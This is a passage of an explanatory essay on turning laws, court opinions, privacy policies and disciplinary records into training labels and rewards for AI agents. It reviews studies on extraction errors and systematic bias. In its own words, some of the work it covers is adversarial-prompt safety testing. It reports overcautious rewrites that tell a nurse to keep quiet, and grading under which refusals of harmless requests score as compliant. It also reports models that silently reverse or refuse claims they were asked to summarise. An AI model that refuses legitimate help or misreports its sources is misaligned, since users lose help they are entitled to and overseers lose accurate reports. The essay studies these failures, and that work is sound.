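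They used 1,000 adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to trick a model into a harmful answer. With GPT-5 as the judge, the share of harmful answers fell from 62% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 57% to 5% for Qwen3-VL-30B and from 81% to 22% for the small model Mistral 7B. A similar procedure using the general principles of Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI method left 15%, 15% and 30% of answers harmful, respectively.

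For confidential information, Delage and colleagues supplied only Article 226-13, which sets a penalty of up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000 for anyone who reveals secret information entrusted to them through their position, profession or a temporary assignment. Under Article 226-14, however, the offence does not apply where the law requires or authorises the disclosure, according to a ministerial answer on the French National Assembly's website and the health ministry's guidance on professional secrecy (Ministère de la Santé, 2025).

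Article 226-14 also lists particular disclosures that are lawful. The Ordre des masseurs-kinésithérapeutes, in *Dispositions du code pénal relatives au secret professionnel* (2023), reproduces the text as Parliament amended it in 2021. The Ordre is the professional body for French physiotherapists. The list covers:

- anyone who tells the authorities about the abuse of a child, or of a person who cannot protect themselves because of age or incapacity;
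- a health professional who reports signs of violence with the victim's consent, or without it if the victim is a child or cannot protect themselves;
- a health professional who reports partner violence that puts an adult's life in immediate danger, when the abuser's control leaves the victim unable to protect themselves;
- health and social workers who warn the prefect, the state's local representative, about a dangerous person who has a weapon or intends to get one;
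- a vet who reports cruelty to an animal.

Someone who makes such a report in good faith faces no civil, criminal or disciplinary liability. Other laws go further and require doctors to disclose. Another answer on the Assemblée nationale's site mentions contagious diseases, births and deaths.

Suppose a nurse asks an AI system how to report bruises she has seen on a child, and it correctly explains whom to contact. *Statutory AI* uses a critique prompt to check whether a response could lead, "even minimally", to a violation of the supplied articles. If only Article 226-13 is supplied, the literal answer is yes, because the nurse would reveal something she learned through her profession. The model might then change good advice into advice to keep quiet. A capable model may have learned about the exception in Article 226-14 during pretraining, but nothing in the supplied text indicates that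 an exception exists.

The experiment was unlikely to expose the problem. Its prompts came from a collection built to elicit harmful answers, and the judges scored mainly for harm. They counted lost usefulness only when a reply became much less relevant. Harmful answers could therefore fall sharply even if the statement of the law on confidentiality was badly incomplete.

Delage and colleagues gave priority to articles with a general definition of the illegal act, which helps explain the omission. Definitions and exceptions often appear in different places, so this method tends to miss the exceptions. Their list for violence also leaves out Article 122-5, which covers self-defence. By contrast, the lawyers' Rule 1.6 contains both the ban and its main exceptions, so copying the whole rule captures them.

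Delage and colleagues suggest that future work could include training. If a developer fine-tuned an agent on the revised answers, the agent would learn from the incomplete law, and its training data would not show which articles were missing.

### Which rules belong together

Documents often state related duties in several places, and a collection full of near-duplicates gives some duties too much weight. Merging the near-duplicates reduces this problem but can also remove content. Datla and colleagues give an example from Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, which under certain conditions allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data to detect bias. The pipeline extracted one rule that the developer must verify and document that other data would not suffice, and another that the developer's records must state why the sensitive data were necessary and why alternatives would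 not work. It treated the two rules as one obligation and merged them.

The Act as adopted in 2024 requires a developer to meet two separate conditions. Other data must actually be inadequate, and the developer must document that conclusion. A merged rule that preserved only the record-keeping would allow a developer to comply by keeping perfect records of a wrong conclusion.

The pipeline's own scores suggest such losses are more than occasional. After merging, GPT-5-mini's coverage fell from 94% to 89%, and the similarity of its requirements to the human versions from 0.56 to 0.50.

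Sorting rules into sections can also separate a ban from its exceptions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built a system that drafts content-moderation policies from web sources. A model picks out key phrases from each rule, an algorithm groups similar phrases, and the model names and summarises each group. If someone sorted the French Penal Code this way, the ban in Article 226-13 might land in a section on secrecy, and most of the exceptions in Article 226-14 might land in sections on violence, children and weapons. A judge model given only the secrecy section would then have the ban without most of its exceptions, even though the collection contained them.

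Wu and colleagues also tested a shortened policy and suggest that heavy compression can remove rare qualifiers that matter in borderline cases, but their evidence is mixed. On advertisements with financial claims, the shorter version lowered F1 from 0.597 to 0.588 when the moderation model answered once, but raised it to 0.614 with a majority vote over several answers. The section written by experts scored much higher, at 0.833 and 0.877. They attribute this gap to company-specific compliance language and disclaimers that are hard to find on the open web. They scored policies by how well a moderation model performed with them, so the study did not measure fidelity to a source document.

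Headings can determine whom a sentence applies to. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, examined the privacy policies of 123 large companies. In 77 of them, he found at least one practice that the company seemed to disclose in specific terms only in a section for one region, such as California. Suppose the sentence "We sell your personal information" appears only in the California section. An extractor would apply it to every user if it ignored the heading, but only to Californians if it took the heading into account. Brackin assumes that such practices usually affect everyone, but he accepts that the text of a policy cannot confirm this. The most faithful record would keep the heading and leave open whether the practice affects users elsewhere.

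### Making principles testable

A reward has to distinguish success from failure, and many sentences in codes and policies give no way to do that. The testability step in *Executable Governance for AI* shows roughly how much of this material a project can lose as a result.

| Document | Distinct rules | Judged testable | Testable from an AI system's inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA privacy rule | 77 | 86% | 31 |
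| Microsoft standard | 140 | 75% | 7 |
| NIST framework | 117 | 44% | 7 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0 |

The pipeline generated example prompts only for the 45 of 385 rules in the last column, and 31 of those 45 come from HIPAA. An agent trained on these examples would be trained mostly on medical privacy, though its developer might describe it as trained on four governance documents. None of the 45 rules come from the AI Act articles, probably because those articles tell companies how to manage risks and keep documentation, which nobody can check by reading a chatbot's reply.

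Instead of dropping a vague principle, a writer can replace it with something concrete. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 files of software developers' instructions to AI coding agents for instructions that matched the Australian government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles. Accountability appeared mainly as a requirement for human approval, and fairness as accessibility and translation into other languages. Transparency meant explaining the agent's work, almost always to developers and project maintainers rather than the software's users.

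The developers did not necessarily start from the principles, and Gao and colleagues point out that some of the instructions may just be good engineering. Still, the files indicate which parts of a principle are easy to turn into instructions. An agent can follow a rule to add text descriptions to images, and a program can check that it did. The principle of fairness also covers whether the finished software treats two groups of people unfairly, which is much harder to check. An extractor told to produce testable rules might likewise favor the parts of a principle that are easy to check.

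Language models need detailed instructions even to recognise a principle in a text. Gao and colleagues had two open models classify the files and compared the results with human labels. The models found an estimated 35% of the files with ethical content when the prompt only defined the principles, and 90% after the researchers added examples of borderline cases. With the final prompt, F1 was 0.96 for accountability but only 0.68 for human-centred values, a much vaguer idea.

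### Examples written from a list of policies

Instead of extracting rules, a developer can give a model the policy and have it write examples of good reasoning. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues call their version AIDSAFE in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). Each AIDSAFE example contains a user's request, a chain of reasoning about the policies, and a reply.

A model first lists what the user might want, including any malicious aims. A second call to the model drafts reasoning and a reply that follow the policies. Two agents then take turns correcting or extending the draft for up to three rounds, stopping early if one simply agrees with the other. Finally, a "refiner" removes repetition and misleading or inconsistent thoughts, and writes the finished version. Mixtral 8x22B performs every step.

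The five policies cover hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and "helpfulness and respectfulness", and each is at most three sentences long. The policy on helpfulness has exactly the same wording as the policy on hate and violence. It forbids abusive content and does not mention being helpful. Kumarage and colleagues nevertheless applied it alone to 5,000 general requests, where the main task was to give a useful answer. They also supplied the correct answers for those requests, which probably limited the damage. If the paper prints the policies as the agents received them, no later stage corrected the mismatch between this policy's name and its text.

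The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, rate from 1 to 5 how closely the reasoning and replies followed the policies. They chose a model because human evaluation of such reasoning is slow and expensive, and people often disagree. The reasoning averaged 4.27, compared with 3.85 when Mixtral wrote everything in a single attempt, and the replies averaged 4.91, compared with 4.85.

The rating has two weaknesses as a measure of fidelity. The grader gave one number for the whole list of policies, so readers can't tell from the score which policy a model misread. The grader also rated whether a text complied with the policies, not whether it represented them correctly. None of the five policies requires the model to help, so a refusal of a harmless request could comply with all of them and score 5.

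Refinement also didn't always bring the reasoning closer to the policies. On a second set of safety prompts, the average rose from 4.22 to 4.47 during the discussion and fell back to 4.24 after refinement. The refiner shortened the reasoning by about a third, and some of what it cut may have been relevant to the policies.

Fine-tuning on the examples made models safer in the researchers' tests. Mistral 7B gave safe replies to 86% of a set of real unsafe prompts, up from 31%. It also answered fewer harmless requests that contain alarming words, 92% compared with 99%. Training on ordinary safe replies lowered that figure further, to 88%, so the drop need not come from the policy's wording. Google's ShieldGemma, the program that judged safety, used its own categories of dangerous, harassing, hateful and sexual content, and had none for fraud. Nobody measured how faithfully the models had learned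 the five policies.

### Learning a code from its breaches

Professional bodies also publish decisions about members who broke their code. These decisions have an advantage over the code because they apply a broad duty to something a person actually did. *Canary in the Mine* (Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to analyse 387 disciplinary decisions about engineers in Quebec from 2010 to 2024. The model summarised each decision and extracted the charges on which the engineer was found guilty. A simple program then picked out the numbers of the violated articles.

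The researchers checked 77 decisions by hand. The model found every violated article (100% recall), and 92% of the articles it listed were correct. Most errors came from suspended proceedings and from sentencing decisions that restated earlier charges. In these cases, the model listed an article because the decision mentioned it, although the council had not found the engineer guilty of that charge in that decision. The M&T Bank records contained a similar mistake on a larger scale.

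This is strong validation of a narrow task. Article numbers have a fixed format and are easy to verify. An agent would need to learn from what the engineer had done and why the council disapproved, but Mackenzie and colleagues did not score how accurately the model described either. They also did not test whether a model can convert the engineers' code itself into rules. None of these studies covers a code of medical ethics.

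Discipline records rarely show good conduct, even when they are extracted accurately. A case begins with a complaint, and people seldom complain about an engineer who checks the calculations and warns the client about a risk. The council then decides whether a breach occurred. An acquittal means the engineer's conduct was at least not punishable, though it may not have been admirable. Mackenzie and colleagues counted only guilty findings.

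The records also depend on what regulators investigate and can prove. Violations of one article on independence and conflicts of interest rose from 9 in 2010–2014 to 39 in 2015–2019 and then fell to 6. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that enforcement increased after the Charbonneau Commission, a public inquiry into corruption in Quebec's construction industry. An agent that used these numbers to judge how often engineers misbehave, or which duties matter most, would partly be measuring the inquiry's effect on enforcement.

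Professional secrecy accounts for only 10 of the 668 violations. An agent could learn from those cases that some disclosures are wrong, but not how an engineer properly handles a confidential document or when disclosure is justified. A developer could have the extractor write an example of proper conduct to match each breach. But the council would not have approved these invented examples, so they would lack the authority that made its decisions attractive.

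### What privacy policies show about accuracy

Researchers can measure errors better in privacy policies, because they have human labels to compare with the models' output. Privacy policies are also easier for models than most codes, since much of the text describes what a company does instead of telling people what they ought to do.

*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) reports the highest scores. Human evaluators checked statements that a language model had extracted against the policies, and accepted 100 of 101 types of data and 400 of 405 data practices as valid, about 99% of each. When the evaluator and the model chose different attributes for a statement, a second evaluator picked the better answer without knowing which was the model's. The model's labels came out significantly ahead in four comparisons, and the human labels in none. The evaluators checked only statements that the model had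 found, so practices it missed did not affect these scores.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions by comparing labels from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with those in OPP-115, a collection of 115 privacy policies that law students had annotated. Average precision was 82% and recall 71% for labels about data that a company collects itself, and 91% and 71% for labels about data that it shares with others. The models therefore missed about three in ten of the items that the students had marked. Aryal and colleagues consider this comparable to the agreement between human annotators, and some of the missing items may be debatable.

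Using several models protects against error less than their agreement suggests. Brackin had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash classify each section of his 123 policies and took the majority's answer. The three agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.858. On OPP-115, the method's kappa against the human majority was 0.629. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the texts differ, but all three models had the same instructions and probably learned from much of the same material, so they may make the same mistakes. Brackin explicitly treats their agreement as a sign of consistency, not correctness.

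Accuracy was 81% on passages where all three human annotators had agreed and 58% where they had not. The annotators' agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 depending on the category. Brackin refined his instructions on the same 123 policies he then analysed, so the close agreement between the models partly reflects instructions tailored to those texts.

OPP-115 dates from 2016 and has no labels for several categories that newer privacy laws made important, including the sale of data, sensitive data and automated decisions. These categories are central to Brackin's findings, but his only check on the models' labels for them is whether the models agree with one another.

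## Which errors lean in one direction

An extractor that gets 95% of court verdicts right can still give a distorted picture of what courts do. Suppose it reads 10,000 rulings, half of which condemn the conduct in question, and mislabels 500 of them. If the errors are random, about 250 turn a condemnation into an approval and about 250 do the reverse, so the recorded share of condemnations stays at about 50%. If all 500 turn an approval into a condemnation, the recorded share rises to 55%, though the extractor is still 95% accurate. Errors that lean in one direction or gather in one kind of case are systematic.

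Collecting more records reduces only the random part. When someone estimates the share of condemned conduct from *n* records, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Here *p* is the share that the extractor labels "condemned" in the long run, and the bias *b* is the distance between *p* and the true share. Chance typically moves the estimate by about 5 percentage points with 100 records and by half a point with 10,000, but the bias is 5 points in both cases.

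Errors can also be concentrated in one type of ruling. If 600 of the 10,000 rulings are on motions to dismiss and all 500 errors are among them, the extractor is wrong about 83% of those rulings and right about all the others, but its overall accuracy is still 95%. Running the extractor again may not reveal this, since the model in the Slovak drink-driving study often repeated its wrong values.

Several factors could push an extractor's errors in one direction, but the evidence for them is uneven, and most of it comes from tasks that only resemble legal extraction.

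### Claims that conflict with a model's training

Developers train models not to spread dangerous or bigoted content, but an extractor has to report such content accurately when a judge quotes it or even relies on it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report claims that conflict with what they have learned.

The researchers built 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document's claim matches what models have learned, for example that infants should sleep on their backs, while the other's contradicts it, for example by saying that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Models then summarised both documents.

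A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. It counted as unfaithful if it hedged or corrected the claim, recast the document as fiction, silently reversed the claim, or if the model refused the task. Another language model did the marking. On a sample of 100 outputs, it agreed every time with the majority of five human annotators on whether the output was faithful. The main measure is the difference between two rates:

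FaithGap = faithful share for matching claims − faithful share for conflicting claims

When the prompt simply asked for a summary, all 22 model versions were more faithful to matching claims than to conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99% of the matching claims and 67% of the conflicting ones, and GPT-4o to 99% and 79%. Larger models tended to have wider gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Asking the larger version to reason before it summarised widened its gap to 40.7 points.

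The results depended heavily on the subject:

| Subject | Example of a conflicting claim | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and science misinformation, social stereotypes | COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA | 30.7 |
| Plain facts and mathematics | The Sun orbits the Earth | 16.8 |
| Contested history, politics and open scientific questions | Immigration reduces the wages of native-born workers | −0.4 |

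Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in mathematics, where a wrong integral is not dangerous or offensive. Models seem to depart from a document when training has firmly taught them a different answer, and to depart further when the document's claim is also harmful.

Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap at different stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest version had a gap of 4.2 points. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, raised the gap to 31.2 points. On the safety subjects, silent reversals rose from 6% of summaries to 47%.

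The researchers then trained their own models on the Tulu 3 data, with and without the examples of safety behaviour such as refusals and warnings. Removing those examples reduced the final gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. Faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on the safety subjects but got slightly worse on facts and mathematics. Safety data therefore causes some of the unfaithfulness to harmful claims, but most of the overall gap has another cause. Even without safety data, the preference stage more than doubled the gap, from 8.7 to 20.2 points.

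Some departures are open refusals. On the safety subjects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 47% of the conflicting documents and reversed only 1%. A developer can see a refusal, but if the software skips refused documents, the finished collection will have too few of the most disturbing cases.

Two other tests are relevant to extraction. When the task was to copy a document's conclusion almost word for word, most of the open models had their smallest gaps, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 45.4 points, the largest in the study. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time when asked directly. They mostly hedged, and only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a claim, so the invented documents probably exaggerate how often models reverse what a source says.

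None of the documents was a court opinion. Most commercial rulings don't conflict with anything a model has learned, so this bias probably doesn't affect them much. It could affect an opinion in which the court relied on a racial stereotype or accepted medical evidence that doctors have since rejected. Even there, the size of the effect is hard to guess, because the average gap was close to zero across the contested subjects, which included a claim that slavery had provided enslaved people with food, shelter and protection. If an extractor does soften such opinions, the records will make past law look kinder than it was, and a reviewer may be slow to object.

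### The reader named in the prompt

The wording of a prompt can also change what a model leaves out. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal cases and half in private disputes. For each criminal case, the models wrote one summary as a judge, one as a prosecutor, one as a defence lawyer and one with no role. For each private dispute, they wrote one as a judge, one as the lawyer for each side and one with no role. Two other models listed the facts and reasons in each decision and checked which ones each summary contained.

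When models wrote summaries as a lawyer for one side, they left out more facts than when they wrote as a judge or with no role. Shorter length does not explain the gap, since o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words and its judge summaries 380. Omissions of the court's reasons followed no stable pattern. Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed ten of the cases and found much the same.

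The prompts explain much of this. The judge's prompt was to give the facts and then the legal arguments. The defence lawyer's prompt was to give arguments that supported the client, facts that backed them up, and replies to likely counterarguments. A model that follows the lawyer's prompt has to be selective, so the experiment is better evidence that models follow partisan prompts than that they have a hidden partisan bias.

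Cho and colleagues also measured whether a summary kept a larger share of the facts that helped one side than of those that hurt it. The differences were small. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, defence summaries favoured the defence by 1.2 percentage points and summaries with no role favoured it by 4.7, but both effects were smaller than their standard deviations. In private disputes, the two evaluators gave different results for which side the summaries with no role favoured.

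In covering the court's reasons, every type of summary of criminal cases leaned against the defence, by 2.5 to 10.5 points. This is not necessarily a fault, because the prosecution won 57% of these cases and a good summary keeps the reasons that decided the outcome. Summaries that Swiss lawyers wrote for a legal blog leaned the same way.

A developer is unlikely to tell the extractor to act as a defence lawyer, but a prompt such as "List every breach of duty in this opinion" also favours one side. An extractor that followed this prompt the way the Swiss summarisers followed theirs would keep the facts that point to a breach and drop the ones that excuse it. Nobody appears to have tested this on extracted labels.

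### From one finding to a general rule

A summary can claim more than its source does. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for three changes: dropping a limit on whom a result applied to, moving a past finding into the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

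All three changes could happen to a court opinion. Suppose a judge finds after a trial that the trustees of one pension plan acted imprudently by buying an expensive class of shares without asking whether a cheaper one was available. An extractor might write "Trustees must buy the cheapest class of shares." That record omits the particular plan and the trustees' failure to ask, and it turns a finding about past conduct into a standing duty.

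The comparison with science is limited because lawyers are supposed to generalise from cases. A precedent governs later disputes that resemble it, so a record that applied only to those trustees would be useless as a norm. The mistake is generalising too far, and how far is too far may be unclear until later courts have decided more cases. An error rate measured on medical or scientific papers therefore can't be used as the rate for judgments.

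The few legal examples do not all err in the same direction. When ChatGPT converted Article 6 of the GDPR, it made the test for consent firmer than the original but read "vital interests" more narrowly than the legal reviewers did. A bias in this direction is plausible in law but has not been measured.

### Stricter than judges

Legal scholars use "formalism" for the practice of following legal rules and precedents whatever the consequences. "Realism" is the view that judges also respond to morality, policy and sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an appeal against a war-crimes conviction. Across versions of the case, the defendant was either remorseful or defiant, and the precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction.

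GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent, and sympathy for the defendant made no significant difference. The judges gave less weight to precedent and were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Law students who took the same test behaved more like GPT-4o. When the researchers told the model to take sympathy into account, its explanations mentioned the defendant's remorse and then dismissed it.

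In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran used a more ordinary dispute. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska does not, so the judge has to choose which state's law to apply. In some versions the case is in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it is in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took that to mean the state where both friends lived.

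In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the designers considered correct, and Gemini 3 Pro matched it. The 61 judges gave that answer in 52% of their decisions, or 61% if each of the eight versions of the case counts equally. They applied the cap 31% of the time, compared with 46% in the designers' answers. Many may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured person's damages by two-thirds. Older models varied more. GPT-4o scored 90%, but GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the friends lived, even in Wyoming.

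Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was a mistake. The South Dakota standard requires judges to consider several connections, including the place of the injury, so a judge who preferred the law of that place may have been using discretion the standard allows. A model's score of 100% under a standard may therefore show only that it gives the same answer to an open question every time.

Both experiments tested how models decide cases, not how they extract norms from them. The results are most relevant to judge models, which also apply rules to facts. If GPT-5 were the judge model, it might penalise an agent for a choice that many federal judges would have made. It is only an inference that an extractor will also rewrite loose standards as firm rules.

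*Judge AI* also points to a bias that no extractor could remove. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Even from a perfectly faithful record of such opinions, an agent would learn a more formalistic version of judging than judges practise. Some people would welcome this, since sympathy for the defendant had no legal relevance to the appeal. But when a judge bends a rule to avoid an injustice without saying so, the record omits a consideration that a developer might have wanted the agent to learn.

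### Disputes that leave no opinion

Posner and Saran used experiments partly because published opinions are an unrepresentative sample. The vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion, and people have a reason to settle when they can predict who would win. A company that has plainly cheated its customers may pay them to avoid a judgment, and an honest company may never be sued. Published opinions are therefore likely to include too many doubtful cases and too few ordinary ones.

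How much this matters depends on what the agent should learn. Doubtful cases help it learn the limits of a duty, but they are a poor guide to how often people break that duty and contain few examples of good conduct, as with the engineers' disciplinary decisions from Quebec.

Developers then narrow the sample themselves. Nay's filters kept less than 3% of the fiduciary opinions. The filter for extensive discussion probably favoured large, hard-fought lawsuits over small ones with two-page rulings. The filter for confidence probably favoured opinions that are easy to read.

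This kind of filter can distort a collection even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose 500 opinions find fraud and 500 do not. Judges who find fraud tend to say so bluntly, while those who do not may say only that the plaintiff has not proved her case. If the extractor is confident about 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, the filter keeps 450 opinions that find fraud and 300 that do not, so courts appear to find fraud in 60% of cases instead of 50%.

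The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had several models label messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant. Claude Opus 4.8's labels matched human ones 17% of the time at its lowest level of confidence and 83% of the time at 0.9 or above. Gemini 3.5 Flash seldom reported low confidence, and its ratings between 0.5 and 0.9 barely predicted agreement with human labels. GPT-4o never reported confidence above 0.9, so a filter set at that level would have discarded nearly all its labels.

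### When a disagreement is not an error

All of this assumes that someone can tell a biased label from a defensible one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that researchers too often treat the human label as the truth. They took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy, from each of 14 political science studies. Thirteen models and three doctoral students were given the same instructions and answered each question for 100 texts per study.

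On the seven questions where the students agreed with one another most, their average agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Apart from the oldest model, the models' agreement with the students ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven questions, the students' agreement fell to 0.28 and the models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

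The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that divided the students. If a share *p* of the models answers yes, 2*p*(1 − *p*) measures how divided they are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. On the questions with higher agreement, this averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. Five specialists who labelled texts from two of the studies also disagreed more where the models had. Pairs of specialists agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models had agreed and 60% of the time on the others. The sample was only 20 texts per study, but the drop is large.

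Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much apparent model error reflects ambiguity in the text or the instructions. When they rewrote the instructions for one study, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. This is good evidence against treating every departure from a human label as bias.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence that they have no shared bias, because a mistake they all make also produces agreement. The questions were also mostly about political texts, and Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap on contested political claims. The two results are compatible, since models may read a speech about taxes much as people do and still misreport a claim about vaccines.

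In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues had 18 models repeat annotation tasks from 21 published studies, then used the labels to test more than 2,000 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about one conclusion in three was wrong. They call it "LLM hacking" when a choice of model, prompt or settings changes a study's result, whether or not the researcher intends it. Liu and colleagues cite the work as evidence that models can be consistent and biased while standard measures rate them as reliable.

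Labels that are accurate on average can produce false conclusions, because conclusions often depend on comparing groups and errors may be more common in one group than another. Suppose state and federal courts each condemn half of the conduct they consider, and a developer has 1,000 opinions from each. The extractor wrongly adds condemnations to 2% of the federal records and 8% of the state ones. Its labels are 95% accurate overall, but state courts now appear to condemn 58% of conduct and federal courts 52%, a difference that is statistically significant by the usual test.

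Baumann and colleagues judged the conclusions against those drawn from human labels, a practice that Nakamura and colleagues question. *Agreement Is Not Quality* tried to avoid this problem by asking an independent expert. Three trained people and five models labelled 2,560 messages from teachers, using a list of 72 codes. The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators as the number of codes both chose divided by the number chosen by at least one of them. It averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, which would normally suggest that the models did worse. But when the expert compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, the expert preferred the human answer 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

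Despite that near-tie, the expert's preference varied by code. For a code about adapting tasks to pupils of different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the models'. For whole-unit lesson planning, the expert more often sided with the models, which applied the code more freely than people did, even though people agreed with one another fairly well. Agreement among humans can therefore also reflect a shared bias. The study used only one expert, though, and another might have sided with the human annotators.

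Legal material contains both kinds of question. Competent lawyers may disagree about whether a judge's reasons amount to mild criticism, and when they do, a label that differs from the reference is only weak evidence of an error. But the text usually shows whether the judge ruled on the conduct at all, and the five negative M&T Bank records are all wrong on this point in the same direction.

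## What a trained agent learns from wrong labels

Suppose a developer gives an agent a reward of +1 for every action that the extractor labelled acceptable and −1 for every action it labelled bad. Some of the labels are wrong. Let *a* be the chance that the extractor labels acceptable conduct bad, and *b* the chance that it labels bad conduct acceptable. Over many records, the average rewards are:

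- acceptable conduct: (1 − *a*) × (+1) + *a* × (−1) = 1 − 2*a*
- bad conduct: *b* × (+1) + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = −1 + 2*b*

If the agent gets a reward of +1 for conduct labeled acceptable and −1 for conduct labeled bad, and the extractor mislabels a fraction *a* of acceptable conduct and *b* of bad conduct, then acceptable conduct gets 2(1 − *a* − *b*) more reward on average. Training therefore favors acceptable conduct whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. Even when the extractor misreads 30% of verdicts in each direction, acceptable conduct averages +0.4 and bad conduct −0.4. When *a* + *b* is exactly 1, both average the same reward and the agent can't learn the difference from the labels, and when it is above 1, training favors bad conduct.

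Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for a widely used training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a verifier (a program or model that checks answers) gives each a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If *p* is the probability of a bad answer and *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, then *p* changes at the rate

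d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here *η* is the speed of training and *σ* is the spread of the rewards. Both are positive, so bad answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. In this theory, errors that leave *J* positive delay the result without changing it. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python programming, its performance rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

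The quantity in this condition appeared earlier in a 2020 paper by Wang, Liu and Li on perturbed rewards, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. They also cite a less reassuring 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, that corrupted rewards in just a few situations can lead to nearly the worst possible outcome. The two results are compatible because the condition on *a* + *b* assumes that errors are equally likely in every situation.

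### Lawful conduct that attracts accusations

Court opinions probably violate that assumption. An extractor that mistakes allegations for findings, as in the M&T Bank records, will often mislabel lawful conduct that a plaintiff called a breach, but seldom conduct nobody complained about. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Conduct | Records | Chance of a wrong label | Average reward |
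|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful, nobody challenged it | 700 | *a* = 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Lawful, but someone alleged it was wrong | 100 | *a* = 0.8 | −0.6 |
| A real breach | 200 | *b* = 0.1 | −0.8 |

Of these 1,000 labels, 170 are wrong. *a* is about 0.19 over all the lawful conduct, so *a* + *b* is about 0.29 and the extractor passes the test comfortably. It passes even if the developer looks only at the challenged conduct, where *a* + *b* is 0.9. Lawful conduct still gets a higher reward than a breach there, but only by 0.2. An agent gains 1.4 by switching from lawful conduct that attracts accusations to lawful conduct that doesn't, so it mainly learns to avoid whatever attracts accusations.

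More records would not change this, because the error is systematic. A reward model trained on the labels could make matters worse. If it distinguishes the three kinds of conduct and gives each its most common label, the 10% errors disappear, but the 80% error becomes 100%. The rewards become +1, −1 and −1, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer challenged lawful conduct to a real breach.

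Rule 1.6, for example, lets American lawyers reveal a client's secret to prevent deaths, but the client may well file a complaint when they do. If the extractor records such complaints as breaches, an agent trained on the records will tend to advise silence even when the rule permits disclosure.

An agent trained on mislabelled allegations would follow a norm that no court set, and anyone able to file a complaint could influence that norm. Some companies might still be content with such an agent, since a lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant who wins, but a developer who wants an agent to avoid lawsuits can ask for that openly.

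### Training that tolerates errors

Most experimental evidence on faulty rewards comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare the reward with the right answer.

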